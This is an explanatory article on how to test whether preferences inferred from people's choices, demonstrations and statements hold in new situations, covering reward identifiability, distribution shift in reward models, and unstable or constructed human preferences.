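# Testing whether an inferred preference holds in situations the person never considered

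## What is inferred, and what counts as a new situation

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from their choices, ratings, demonstrations and statements. Shopping sites, household robots and chat assistants rely on it because nobody can list in advance what they would want in every case. The evidence about a person covers a limited range of situations, but the estimate is used outside that range. Checking that it still matches what the person wants there is different from checking that it fits the evidence.

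Suppose an assistant that books travel has seen a traveller choose the train over a flight ten times, and each time the train was both cheaper and cleaner. The assistant must now book an eleventh trip without asking, and this time the train is cleaner but costs more. The earlier choices fit both a traveller who cares about emissions, who would now want the train, and one who was saving money, who would now want the flight.

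The assistant's belief about the traveller is an inferred preference. The ten trips that supplied the evidence are the source situations, and the eleventh is a target situation. The preference has transferred if the assistant, with no further evidence, picks what the traveller would have picked on the eleventh trip. If the traveller only ever cared about emissions, the low price was a surface cue, a feature that accompanied the preferred option but did not matter to the person.

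### From behaviour to a reward

Most methods store an inferred preference as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. The evidence comes mainly in three forms: comparisons, in which the person picks one of two options; demonstrations, in which the person does the task and the system looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour; and statements, in which the person says something about what they want. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reviews the methods for inferring reward functions from demonstrations.

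These look like very different kinds of data, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one description fits them all: the person chooses from a set of options and tends to choose what has the higher reward. For a comparison, the set is the two options on display. For a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done instead. For a statement, it is everything the person could have said, and the system must first translate each sentence into the behaviour it describes before it can give the sentence a reward at all. The catch is that in a demonstration or a statement nobody writes the set down. The system has to guess it, and a wrong guess can spoil the inferred reward. (Finer divisions exist. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, work with six, adding ratings, corrections and two kinds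 of description.)

A person's choice of words can help reveal their preferences, because they could have said something else. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The sentence picks out one flight, but it also suggests that the customer wants it because of the airline, since they could have called the same flight "the expensive one".

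For comparisons, the standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that the person will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 times in 100. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50 in 100. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82 in 100.

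Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice made. In the case above, the penalty is about 0.2 if the person picked A and 1.7 if they picked B, so a surprising choice changes the rewards much more than an expected one.

A reward model is a trained network that scores a language model's answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers commonly make one by fine-tuning an existing network, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose. They can then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward.

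In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the ingredients of that single score, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. Lambert also objects that the theory behind a single score assumes stable preferences, while real ones drift and depend on how someone frames the question. So when an inferred preference fails to hold in a new situation, the inference may have been bad, or the person may want something different by now.

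### Held-out tests and transfer tests

Researchers usually check a trained model by testing how well it predicts data held back from training. For the traveller, that might mean learning from eight trips and predicting the other two. The assistant would score perfectly whether it had concluded "clean" or "cheap", because the train was again both on those two trips. It could still get the eleventh trip wrong.

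A transfer test takes its cases from the target situations, which differ systematically from the source situations. This difference is called distribution shift.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran both tests on the same reward models. One of these, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, was trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments about which of two assistant answers is better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the answer people preferred above the other, and random guessing would get 50%. The model's accuracy was 79.3% on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on pairs from Anthropic Helpful, another collection of human judgments about helpfulness.

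Not all of that 18-point fall is failed transfer. The same network reached only 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained directly on it, so about 7 of the points seem to come from that collection being harder to predict in general. The remaining drop of nearly 12 points is hard to interpret because the two collections differ in almost everything. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the prompts and judging procedures differ too. The judgments also came from separate labelling efforts, so some of the drop may arise because the network correctly inferred one group's preferences and was then tested on another's.

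A confident model may also fail in a new situation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared reward models trained on different collections and tested on one common set. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF put reasonably wide gaps between the rewards of better and worse answers, but they did worse than a model trained on SHP, whose comparisons better covered those in the test.

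### Four kinds of novelty

Calling a case "in" or "out" of distribution is crude, because cases can be new in different ways and to different degrees. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. If a network is trained to recognise forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork is new in only one respect, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is new in several. If the training set includes forks with three and five tines but not four, a four-tined fork is new even though it falls within the range of the training examples. The network may handle one of these cases and fail on another.

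For preferences, four kinds of novelty are worth keeping apart.

A situation can be new because its topic is new. Suppose the traveller needs a new heating system, and the assistant must recommend a gas boiler or a heat pump. The choice still involves cost and emissions, but nothing in the record concerns heating. Someone who cares about emissions when planning a holiday may not care about them when heating their home.

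The eleventh trip combines known considerations in a new way. The assistant has seen price and emissions vary, but it has never seen a choice in which the cheaper option had higher emissions.

One kind of new situation is an environment where actions have different consequences. Suppose a traveller who takes trains to keep emissions low visits a country where the trains run on old diesel engines and a full electric coach is cleaner. An assistant that had stored the habit "book the train" would book the wrong thing. One that had stored a reward for low emissions would book the coach, provided it knew about the engines. Arora and Doshi give this as a reason for inferring a reward function rather than a policy (a direct rule from situations to actions), since even a slight change in how the world responds can make a policy useless and leave the reward intact. The advantage disappears if the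 assistant had mistakenly stored a reward for low fares.

A situation can be new because a concept the person relies on no longer clearly applies. If an airline sells a ticket with carbon offsets included, further facts about the ticket may not settle whether the flight is "clean", because the traveller formed their idea of "clean" without having to account for offsets. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an extreme version, in which a goal refers to atoms and the agent's new physics has no clear place for them.

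Real cases mix these kinds freely. So do many tests, and then nobody can say which kind of novelty caused a failure.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) separates two faults in robots that learn from demonstrations. In the first, the inferred reward is wrong from the start, but the demonstrations happen not to expose it. For example, someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee well clear of a laptop, meaning that liquids should stay away from electronics, and the robot learns to avoid laptops. In the second, the robot has the right reward for everything it has seen but assigns arbitrary values to anything else. A robot that learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class may have no sensible value for modelling clay. The closest match to a paintbrush is a dish scrubber by appearance and a toothbrush by name, and recognising that clay is similar requires knowing what the bag is for.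 Both faults produce the same wrong answer on a test, but fixing the first requires evidence that would rule out "avoid laptops", while fixing the second requires a better way of relating new objects to old ones.

### The parts of a transfer test

Any transfer test has five parts. The source evidence is whatever the system learned from. The target cases are the new situations in which it must judge or act. The answer key is the set of judgments the tester treats as correct. The score measures how closely the system's answers match the key, and pairwise accuracy is the most common score for reward models. The baseline is the result that another method, such as a simpler model or one trained directly on the target situations, achieves on the same cases. The 72.6% above was a baseline, and the 61.0% would be hard to interpret without it.

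One of the best examples is a forecast of rail ridership from the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building BART, an electric rail system. The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalls the episode in Access Magazine, wanted to forecast, before BART opened, how many people would commute on it. The source evidence was a survey of how commuters chose among the existing ways to get to work. McFadden's model was in effect the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. The target cases were the same commutes with BART added, and the answer key was what people did once it was running, which the team learned by going back to the same people in 1975. The model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and the true figure was 6.2%. The official forecast, which serves as the baseline, was about 15%.

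That result is weaker evidence for transfer than it appears, because McFadden concedes the team was "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977) took a model fitted to 771 workers from before BART opened and compared its predictions with later behaviour, separately for each way of travelling. The model predicted that 7.5% would walk to BART, but only 0.6% (four people) did. It underestimated driving to BART, predicting 3.9% when the actual share was 5.2%.

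Kenneth Train concluded that the forecast was wrong partly because walking to BART had some quality that no earlier way of commuting shared, so choices made before BART existed could not show what people thought of that quality. The forecast had assumed that the unlisted qualities of walking to BART were the same as those of walking to a bus. Some of the errors, however, arose because the 1975 data understated walking times to bus stops, having taken them from planners' maps that included bus lines nobody had built yet. A tester who describes the target cases wrongly can mistake the resulting errors for a failure of the inferred preference.

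Waiting two years for people to reveal their preferences is rarely practical. To test their flight-booking agent, Lin and colleagues instead assigned preferences in advance. They paired online workers in a game where one player, the customer, received a secret list of weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops. The customer described the best of three flights in their own words, and the other player then had to choose well from new sets of three, or ask for help and earn less. The researchers trained models on these conversations and tested them on option sets they had not seen. Their model, which used the customer's wording as evidence about the weights, was 12% more accurate in relative terms than models that used the wording only to identify a flight.

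Because the researchers set the weights, they know exactly which flight those weights favour in any new set, which a survey of commuters could not establish. But the customers were acting out assigned preferences. A weighted sum of eight features also gives a score to any flight, including ones a real traveller would have to stop and think about.

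## Why past choices leave new cases open

A weighted sum is a crude picture of a person, but it makes it possible to calculate exactly what the traveller's ten trips left open. Suppose the traveller's reward for a trip is

r = −(a × price in euros + b × emissions in kg)

where a and b are unknown weights, neither of them negative. Suppose also that every option on those ten trips had emissions, in kilograms, equal to twice its price in euros. A typical choice was a train at 30 euros and 60 kg against a flight at 90 euros and 180 kg. Putting 2 × price in place of emissions gives

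r = −(a + 2b) × price

So we can infer only the sum a + 2b from the choices, not the individual weights. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of that sum determines how consistently the traveller takes the cheaper option, so enough choices would let us estimate it accurately. If the sum is 1, the traveller might care only about money (a = 1, b = 0), only about emissions (a = 0, b = 0.5), or about some mixture on the line between these two points.

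The eleventh trip offers a train at 150 euros and 20 kg or a flight at 60 euros and 120 kg.

| Weights | Reward of train | Reward of flight | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | −150 | −60 | Flight |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | −80 | −60 | Flight |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.4 | −38 | −60 | Train |
| a = 0, b = 0.5 | −10 | −60 | Train |

With a = 1 − 2b, the flight's reward is always −60, because its emissions are again twice its price. The train's reward is −150 + 280b, which exceeds −60 when b is above 90/280, or about 0.32.

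More trips like the first ten would not help, because every pair of weights on the line predicts them equally well. If an assistant began by treating all values of b from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely, it would estimate a 36% chance that the traveller wants the train, and that estimate would still be 36% after ten thousand more such trips.

In practice the assistant may not notice the tie. Many fitting methods penalize large weights, and among the pairs that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. With those weights, the assistant would book the train. If a programmer had recorded the prices in cents instead of euros, the same method would have put nearly all the weight on price, and the assistant would book the flight. Both versions make the same predictions about the first ten trips.

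A single choice off the line does more. If the traveller chooses without error and takes the train on the eleventh trip, b must be at least 0.32. (Experiments that deliberately correlate two features and then separate them depend on this arithmetic.)

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a reward from behaviour, and it doesn't depend on a coincidence in prices. The system watches someone act in an environment, which has states (situations the person can be in), actions, and dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action). It also assumes a discount, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out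 which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without changing behaviour. It moves reward between earlier and later steps by assigning any number Φ(s) to each state s and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted total for any route, each later state's number is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the starting state's number remains. That number is the same whatever the person does next.

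The cancellation depends on using the right discount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with a direct route and a route through an intermediate stop. For instance, if the stop is Lyon, we could add 90 to the reward for travelling there and subtract 100 from the reward for travelling onward. At a discount of 0.9 the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, but at 0.89 the route through Lyon gains 1 point. If both changes were a thousand times larger, it would gain 1,000 points, which could easily reverse the recommendation. The altered rewards would still perfectly fit the behaviour of someone who discounts at 0.9.

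The other change concerns luck. Suppose a train's reward is x if it arrives on time and y if it arrives late, and in the source environment it is on time three times in four. Whether to board depends on the average, 0.75x + 0.25y. If behaviour fixes that average at 10, many pairs fit:

| On time (x) | Late (y) | Average when on time 75% of the time | Average when on time 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
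| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | −320 | 10 | −100 |
| −80 | 280 | 10 | 100 |

The last column could contain any number, because the new odds give a second equation in the same two unknowns, and the two equations have a solution whenever the odds differ. We can reasonably assume that the traveller doesn't enjoy delays, but this only rules out a new average above 10 and sets no lower limit.

Skalse and colleagues proved this in general. If we assign an arbitrary number to every combination of state and action where the source and target dynamics differ, some reward fits the source data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected one-step rewards in the target environment. This holds for any true reward and any two sets of dynamics.

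The theorem applies to data that stay the same when reward moves between an action's possible outcomes while the average stays fixed, which includes demonstrations under all the standard models of how people act. It also requires that the reward can depend on the state the action leads to. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, x and y must be equal and this ambiguity disappears. The ambiguity also makes no difference where the dynamics stay the same. The theorem shows that a bad reward exists among those that fit the data, not that a system will choose it. Which reward it chooses depends on the method's built-in biases, as with euros and cents.

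The theorem does not always apply to comparisons. Someone who compares an on-time journey with a late one gives direct evidence about x and y. Skalse and colleagues showed that people's choices determine the reward of every step that is possible in the source environment if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and compare fragments of behaviour of any length, including a single step against nothing happening. The choices do not determine the rewards of steps that are impossible there. If trains never went to the wrong city at home, the comparisons contain no evidence about how bad that would be.

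A small change in dynamics can make two rewards that agreed on every step favor opposite directions. Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. The other directions work the same way. The first reward gives 3 for landing straight right, −3 for straight left and 0 otherwise. The second gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, right is the best direction under the first reward and the worst under the second.

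They also proved that this can happen with any difference in dynamics, even a slight one that affects only one state. Some rewards that fit the source behaviour equally well are as far apart as a reward and its exact reverse, on a scale that compares how two rewards rank policies. The same holds for any change in the discount, provided the person's actions affect what happens next.

A new starting state is harmless by comparison. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment, they still do when the agent starts somewhere else. A policy specifies what to do in every state, so a different start changes only which parts of the policy the agent uses. An assistant that had learned the right policy for the whole rail network could plan trips from Marseille as well as from Paris.

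This assumes that the data cover the whole network. A traveller who never makes a mistake may never pass through Marseille, which would leave little evidence of what they would want there.

### What a second environment adds

If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, the chance outcome of an action is no longer a source of ambiguity, but potential shaping still is. Its effect on an action's reward now depends on where the action is likely to lead, so two reward functions that are equivalent under one set of dynamics may have different optimal actions under another. This makes a preference inferred from a single environment less reliable in new ones, but it also means that watching the person in a second environment helps distinguish between those reward functions.

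Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define success by what a learned reward leads a system to do. Find the best policy for the learned reward under new dynamics P, then score that policy by the true reward of the expert, their word for whoever gave the demonstrations. The learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for every P in the set,

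best possible score under P − score of the learned reward's policy under P ≤ ε

This is less strict than requiring the person's own answer every time, because the system may choose differently when little is at stake.

Each expert's choices narrow the possible rewards to the true one plus any potential shaping under that expert's dynamics. If two experts want the same things but face different dynamics, the true reward must lie in both sets of possible rewards. For the traveller, each set is a line. Suppose the true weights are a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, so the traveller would take the flight on the eleventh trip. Choices at home give a + 2b = 1. Choices in a country where emissions are half the price give a + 0.5b = 0.625, and only the true weights satisfy both equations.

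A small error distorts the inferred preference more when the second country is similar to the first. If emissions there were 2.1 times the price, the second equation would be a + 2.1b = 1.025, which also shares a single solution with the first. But if the system overestimated that sum by just 0.01, it would infer b = 0.35 and book the train. With the same error in the country with the ratio of 0.5, it would infer b = 0.24 and still correctly book the flight.

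*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two experts in different environments are enough to identify the reward, assuming their policies are known perfectly. The only changes to the reward that would leave both experts' policies the same must be constants, which add the same amount to every step and so don't affect the best policy. The paper also proves that identification fails in environments with exogenous variables, which are parts of the situation that actions cannot affect, such as the weather.

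Meeting that condition is not enough when the number of demonstrations is finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe two experts who both want to be in a particular state. In one environment, actions have no effect on where the expert goes, and in the other, one action changes the odds very slightly. The condition technically holds, but the exact opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, because they could do so little to get what they wanted. A system using that reward does very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

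They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle, θ, between the sets of changes that each environment leaves unnoticed. (Constants go unnoticed everywhere, so the angle leaves them out.) If both experts come within ε̂ of the best score under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every possible dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

The constants η and σ depend on how noisy the experts are and which rewards are possible. When the angle θ is small, doubling it cuts the bound to about a quarter of its previous value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour concede that the constants tend to make ε much larger than ε̂, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks.

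The researchers tested the idea on a windy grid, where the wind sometimes pushes an agent one square further than it meant to go. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers tried four wind strengths and between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped meanings. The windless grid is a good check because a system that had memorised which action to take would fail there.

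Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. Their result differs from the slippery floor example because they assume that the reward has a limited size and cannot depend on where an action happens to lead. The limit on size also matters in the example of the late trains. If the share of trains on time fell only from 75% to 74%, x and y would have to be 11,000 points apart for the average to move from 10 to −100. If they could be at most 50 points apart, the average could move by only half a point.

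In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which dynamics to observe when rewards, like the traveller's, are weighted sums of known features. They find that some combinations of weights have no effect on behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. If a combination has no effect in any available environment, the error it causes elsewhere cannot be corrected.

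Someone with only one source environment has to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this choice explicitly by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. A common version gives an "outside option", such as staying put, the same set value in every state. Their guarantees then cover how accurately a system estimates that reward and how well it acts on it in the target environment, but not whether the choice suits the person. The common version would be wrong for a traveller who minds being stuck in a strange city more than being stuck at home, and behaviour in the source environment cannot correct the mistake.

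### Assumptions about people, and what they mean for tests

All these results assume a rule that connects what people want to what they do. Skalse and Abate analysed the three most common rules to find which mistakes about the person still allow the learned reward to rank policies correctly in the source environment.

| Rule | What the person does | Mistakes it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None, and the ranking is usually uncertain even without mistakes |
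| Boltzmann rationality | Takes an action more often the more reward it leads to | Misjudging how noisy the person is |
| Maximal causal entropy | Maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably | Misjudging the size of the bonus |

If the aim is only to find the best policy, Boltzmann rationality allows for more error, because the person only needs to take the best actions most often. None of the rules allows for a mistake about the dynamics or the discount the person was acting on.

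The negative results hold under all three rules, but the positive ones need a particular kind of noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that experts take every action at least occasionally. Their guarantee gets weaker as experts become more predictable, because someone who always takes the flight shows that it is better but not by how much. Villin and colleagues assume that the system knows how noisy the expert is, and Hao and colleagues assume that the source behaviour follows the noisy rule exactly. When experts break the rule, the guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and of Villin and colleagues still hold, but with an extra error that depends on how far the experts fall short.

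People systematically depart from the standard rules for how preferences lead to choices. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and respond to risk in ways those rules leave out. A traveller who keeps putting off booking and ends up paying more may still care a lot about money. Learning the decision rule and the reward together does not solve this. Skalse and Abate also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that when a system looks for the simplest joint explanation of a single stream of behaviour, degenerate explanations are always available.

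A tester should therefore first record what changes between source and target. If only the starting state changes, a pass is weak evidence, because a reward that would fail under new dynamics can still pass. A harder test changes what actions lead to in ways that affect the best choice. If the system learned from several environments, the tester should also report how different they were, because two countries with ratios of 2 and 2.1 provide little more evidence than one.

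It also helps to refit the model with different units, a different normalisation or a different random start. If its predictions for the source situations stay the same but its prediction for the target situation changes, the evidence did not determine the target prediction, and a correct one was partly luck.

Scores should depend on decisions, because weights that look very different, such as a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0.5, b = 0.25, can both lead to the flight on the eleventh trip. When a test uses simulated people, some of them should break the rule the system assumes, for example by discounting the way real people do. Otherwise a system could pass because its assumptions match the simulation, yet still misjudge a real traveller's preferences.

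## Where the right answer for an unconsidered case comes from

Suppose the assistant books the train for the eleventh trip. To mark that choice right or wrong, a tester needs to know what the traveller wanted, but the traveller may never have thought about paying 90 euros more for a cleaner journey. The tester can get the right answer from five main sources.

| Source of the key | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
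|---|---|---|
| A reward the experimenter fixed in advance | The system recovered that reward well enough to choose by it in new cases | Whether real people's preferences have that form |
| The same person, asked later | The system predicts what this person says when asked | Whether they would say it again next week |
| Other people | The system predicts the common view | Whether it knows anything about this person in particular |
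| Experts | The system agrees with informed judgment | Whether the person would make the same trade-offs |
| A language model's guess at the person's answer | Two systems agree about the person | Whether either of them is right |

### A reward the experimenter knows

Lin and colleagues used this kind of key when they gave players secret weights for flights, and testers of chat assistants do something similar with invented user profiles. A formula can then mark every new case. But if people supply the test answers, knowing their reward may not be enough to predict what they will say.

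Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a driving game and its rewards. A vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. People then compared short stretches of driving. Suppose two paths start five squares from the goal and last three moves. On path A the vehicle picks up two coins but ends eight squares from the goal. On path B it finds no coins and ends two squares away. Two people who want the same thing from the game can still prefer different paths. Someone who adds up the points earned so far will prefer A, which has −1 to B's −3. But the best total B can still reach is 45, against 41 for A, so someone who judges the quality of the driving will prefer B.

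Partial return is the sum of the points earned along a path, and regret is how far the path falls short of the best possible play. The researchers taught one group of ten people to judge by partial return, taught another ten to judge by regret, and gave a third ten no rule. Everyone then compared paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The partial-return group followed their rule in the new game significantly more closely than the untrained group did, but the regret group did not follow theirs significantly more closely than the untrained group did.

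The researchers suspect that the regret group were tired, because regret is harder to calculate and its members reported more trouble focusing. They also point out that the untrained group already judged largely by regret, which left little room to improve. Ten people per group is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The partial-return result shows that people's way of answering can carry over to a new domain independently of what they want there. If the same people supply the source evidence and the answer key, a system can score well partly by learning how they answer. A system with exactly the right reward can also lose marks on pairs like A and B if it assumes the wrong rule for how people answer. When the tester knows the reward, it is safer to measure how much of it the system's behaviour earns. By that measure, both kinds of training helped, because rewards learned from either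 trained group's answers in the new game led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the untrained group's.

### Asking the same person again

The person's own later answer fits the definition of transfer most closely, and the BART forecast was scored against it. It is an imperfect standard, though, because people contradict themselves.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answer when they face the same moral choice again. Online participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, judging 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features so that people were less likely to recognise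 these pairs. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, future working hours and obesity.

In the second study, people gave their own usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 12 to 14% of the time, and the researchers put the rate across both studies at around 10–18%. All but 5 of the 52 people changed an answer at least once.

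The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person switched answers (the rank correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54). This is only a correlation, and someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either one without having changed their mind. Haste does not seem to be the reason for switching, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern (on one pair, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just as the controversial ones did.

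The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, since even two models of a simulated participant who followed one rule perfectly agreed on just 88.6% of pairs.

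Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. Some participants seemed to simplify their approach over time and consider fewer features, while others varied without any clear pattern. Which answer to use as the key depends on why the person changed it. If they thought harder and decided that obesity is irrelevant, the later answer is better, but if they were just tired in the last session, the earlier one is. A tester can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and so should ask people why they changed.

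### How self-disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose we ask the traveller about the same trip on many different days, and they pick the train on 80% of them. If we use their answer from a single day as the answer key, a system that always picks the train will be right 80% of the time. No system can do better unless it can predict which days are the exceptions. A system that imitated the traveller perfectly, picking the train 80% of the time, would match the key only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and so would the traveller's own answer on a second day.

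This ceiling can make a preference look as if it failed to transfer. Say the traveller always gives the same answer in clear cases and gives their usual answer 75% of the time in close calls:

| Test | Clear cases | Close calls | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source situations | 90 | 10 | 97.5% |
| Target situations | 40 | 60 | 85% |

The score of a system that correctly predicted the traveller's usual answer in every case would drop 12.5 points between these tests. Target situations may well contain more close decisions, because testers often build them around conflicting considerations.

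To estimate the ceiling, a tester can ask every question twice. Let q be the share of questions that get the same answer both times. If answers on different days are independent, the ceiling lies between q and (1 + √(2q − 1))/2. In the target situations above, q would be 77.5%, so the ceiling would be between 77.5% and about 87%. If a system scored 95% there, the tester should suspect that it had seen the answers or influenced them.

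Asking the traveller the same question several times raises the highest score a system can expect. If the answer key is the majority of three answers, a system that always picks the train scores about 90% instead of 80%. The key then reflects the traveller's usual preference, which is probably what we want a booking assistant to follow, but it would hide a real change of mind between the first answer and the third.

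### Other people, experts and language models

Asking other people is easier than asking the person, and it can look almost as good. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, trained models on two sets of kidney choices. On one set, with their best-performing method, separate models for each person averaged 91.9% accuracy, and a single model for everyone reached 91.5%. On the other, the single model did slightly better, at 90.9% against 89.9%.

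But these were mostly random pairs, many of which were probably easy. On one controversial pair in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A, while individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Marking everyone against the majority would count nearly half of the answers as wrong, even though most of the people giving them had a fairly steady view. Other people's answers are therefore a poor standard for judging an inferred preference in cases where individuals differ.

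The majority view can also depend on whom the tester includes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the human ratings that developers use to train language models. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also warn that consistent raters can still be answering different questions, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each rater twice would not reveal this difference.

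Experts are most useful where the question is partly factual. A climate scientist could correct the traveller's belief about which ticket is cleaner, but has no special authority over how much the traveller should pay for it. Experts may also weigh considerations differently because they have more at stake. Boerstler and colleagues concede that doctors or kidney patients might have answered differently from their online volunteers.

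A language model can guess the traveller's answer to thousands of new cases in minutes. But if its only evidence is the same ten trips, it also can't tell whether price or emissions explains the traveller's choices, so it has to rely on assumptions about what people are usually like. A tested system with similar training may make the same assumptions, and the two would agree for reasons that have nothing to do with this traveller. The tester should at least check a sample of the guesses against the traveller's own answers, especially where price and emissions conflict.

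### If there is no preference until someone asks

The traveller may have no existing preference about the eleventh trip. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. In a later book they edited, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people may use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

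The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. One had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. For these people, an answer key built from choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one built from prices.

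The reversal also occurs without gambling. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, in which 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would pick the programme that saved more lives.

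A constructed preference may not last, either. Simon (2008) found evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without being bound by them in later decisions. If so, even a sincere answer about the eleventh trip may be weak evidence of what the person will prefer on the twelfth.

This is a serious problem for testing, but it does not affect every new case. Nobody in the kidney study had considered those particular patients before, yet people still gave the same answer to the easy pairs 99% of the time. A person without a stored answer can still have values that settle the question as soon as it comes up. The problem is most serious in close calls and when different ways of asking bring different considerations to mind.

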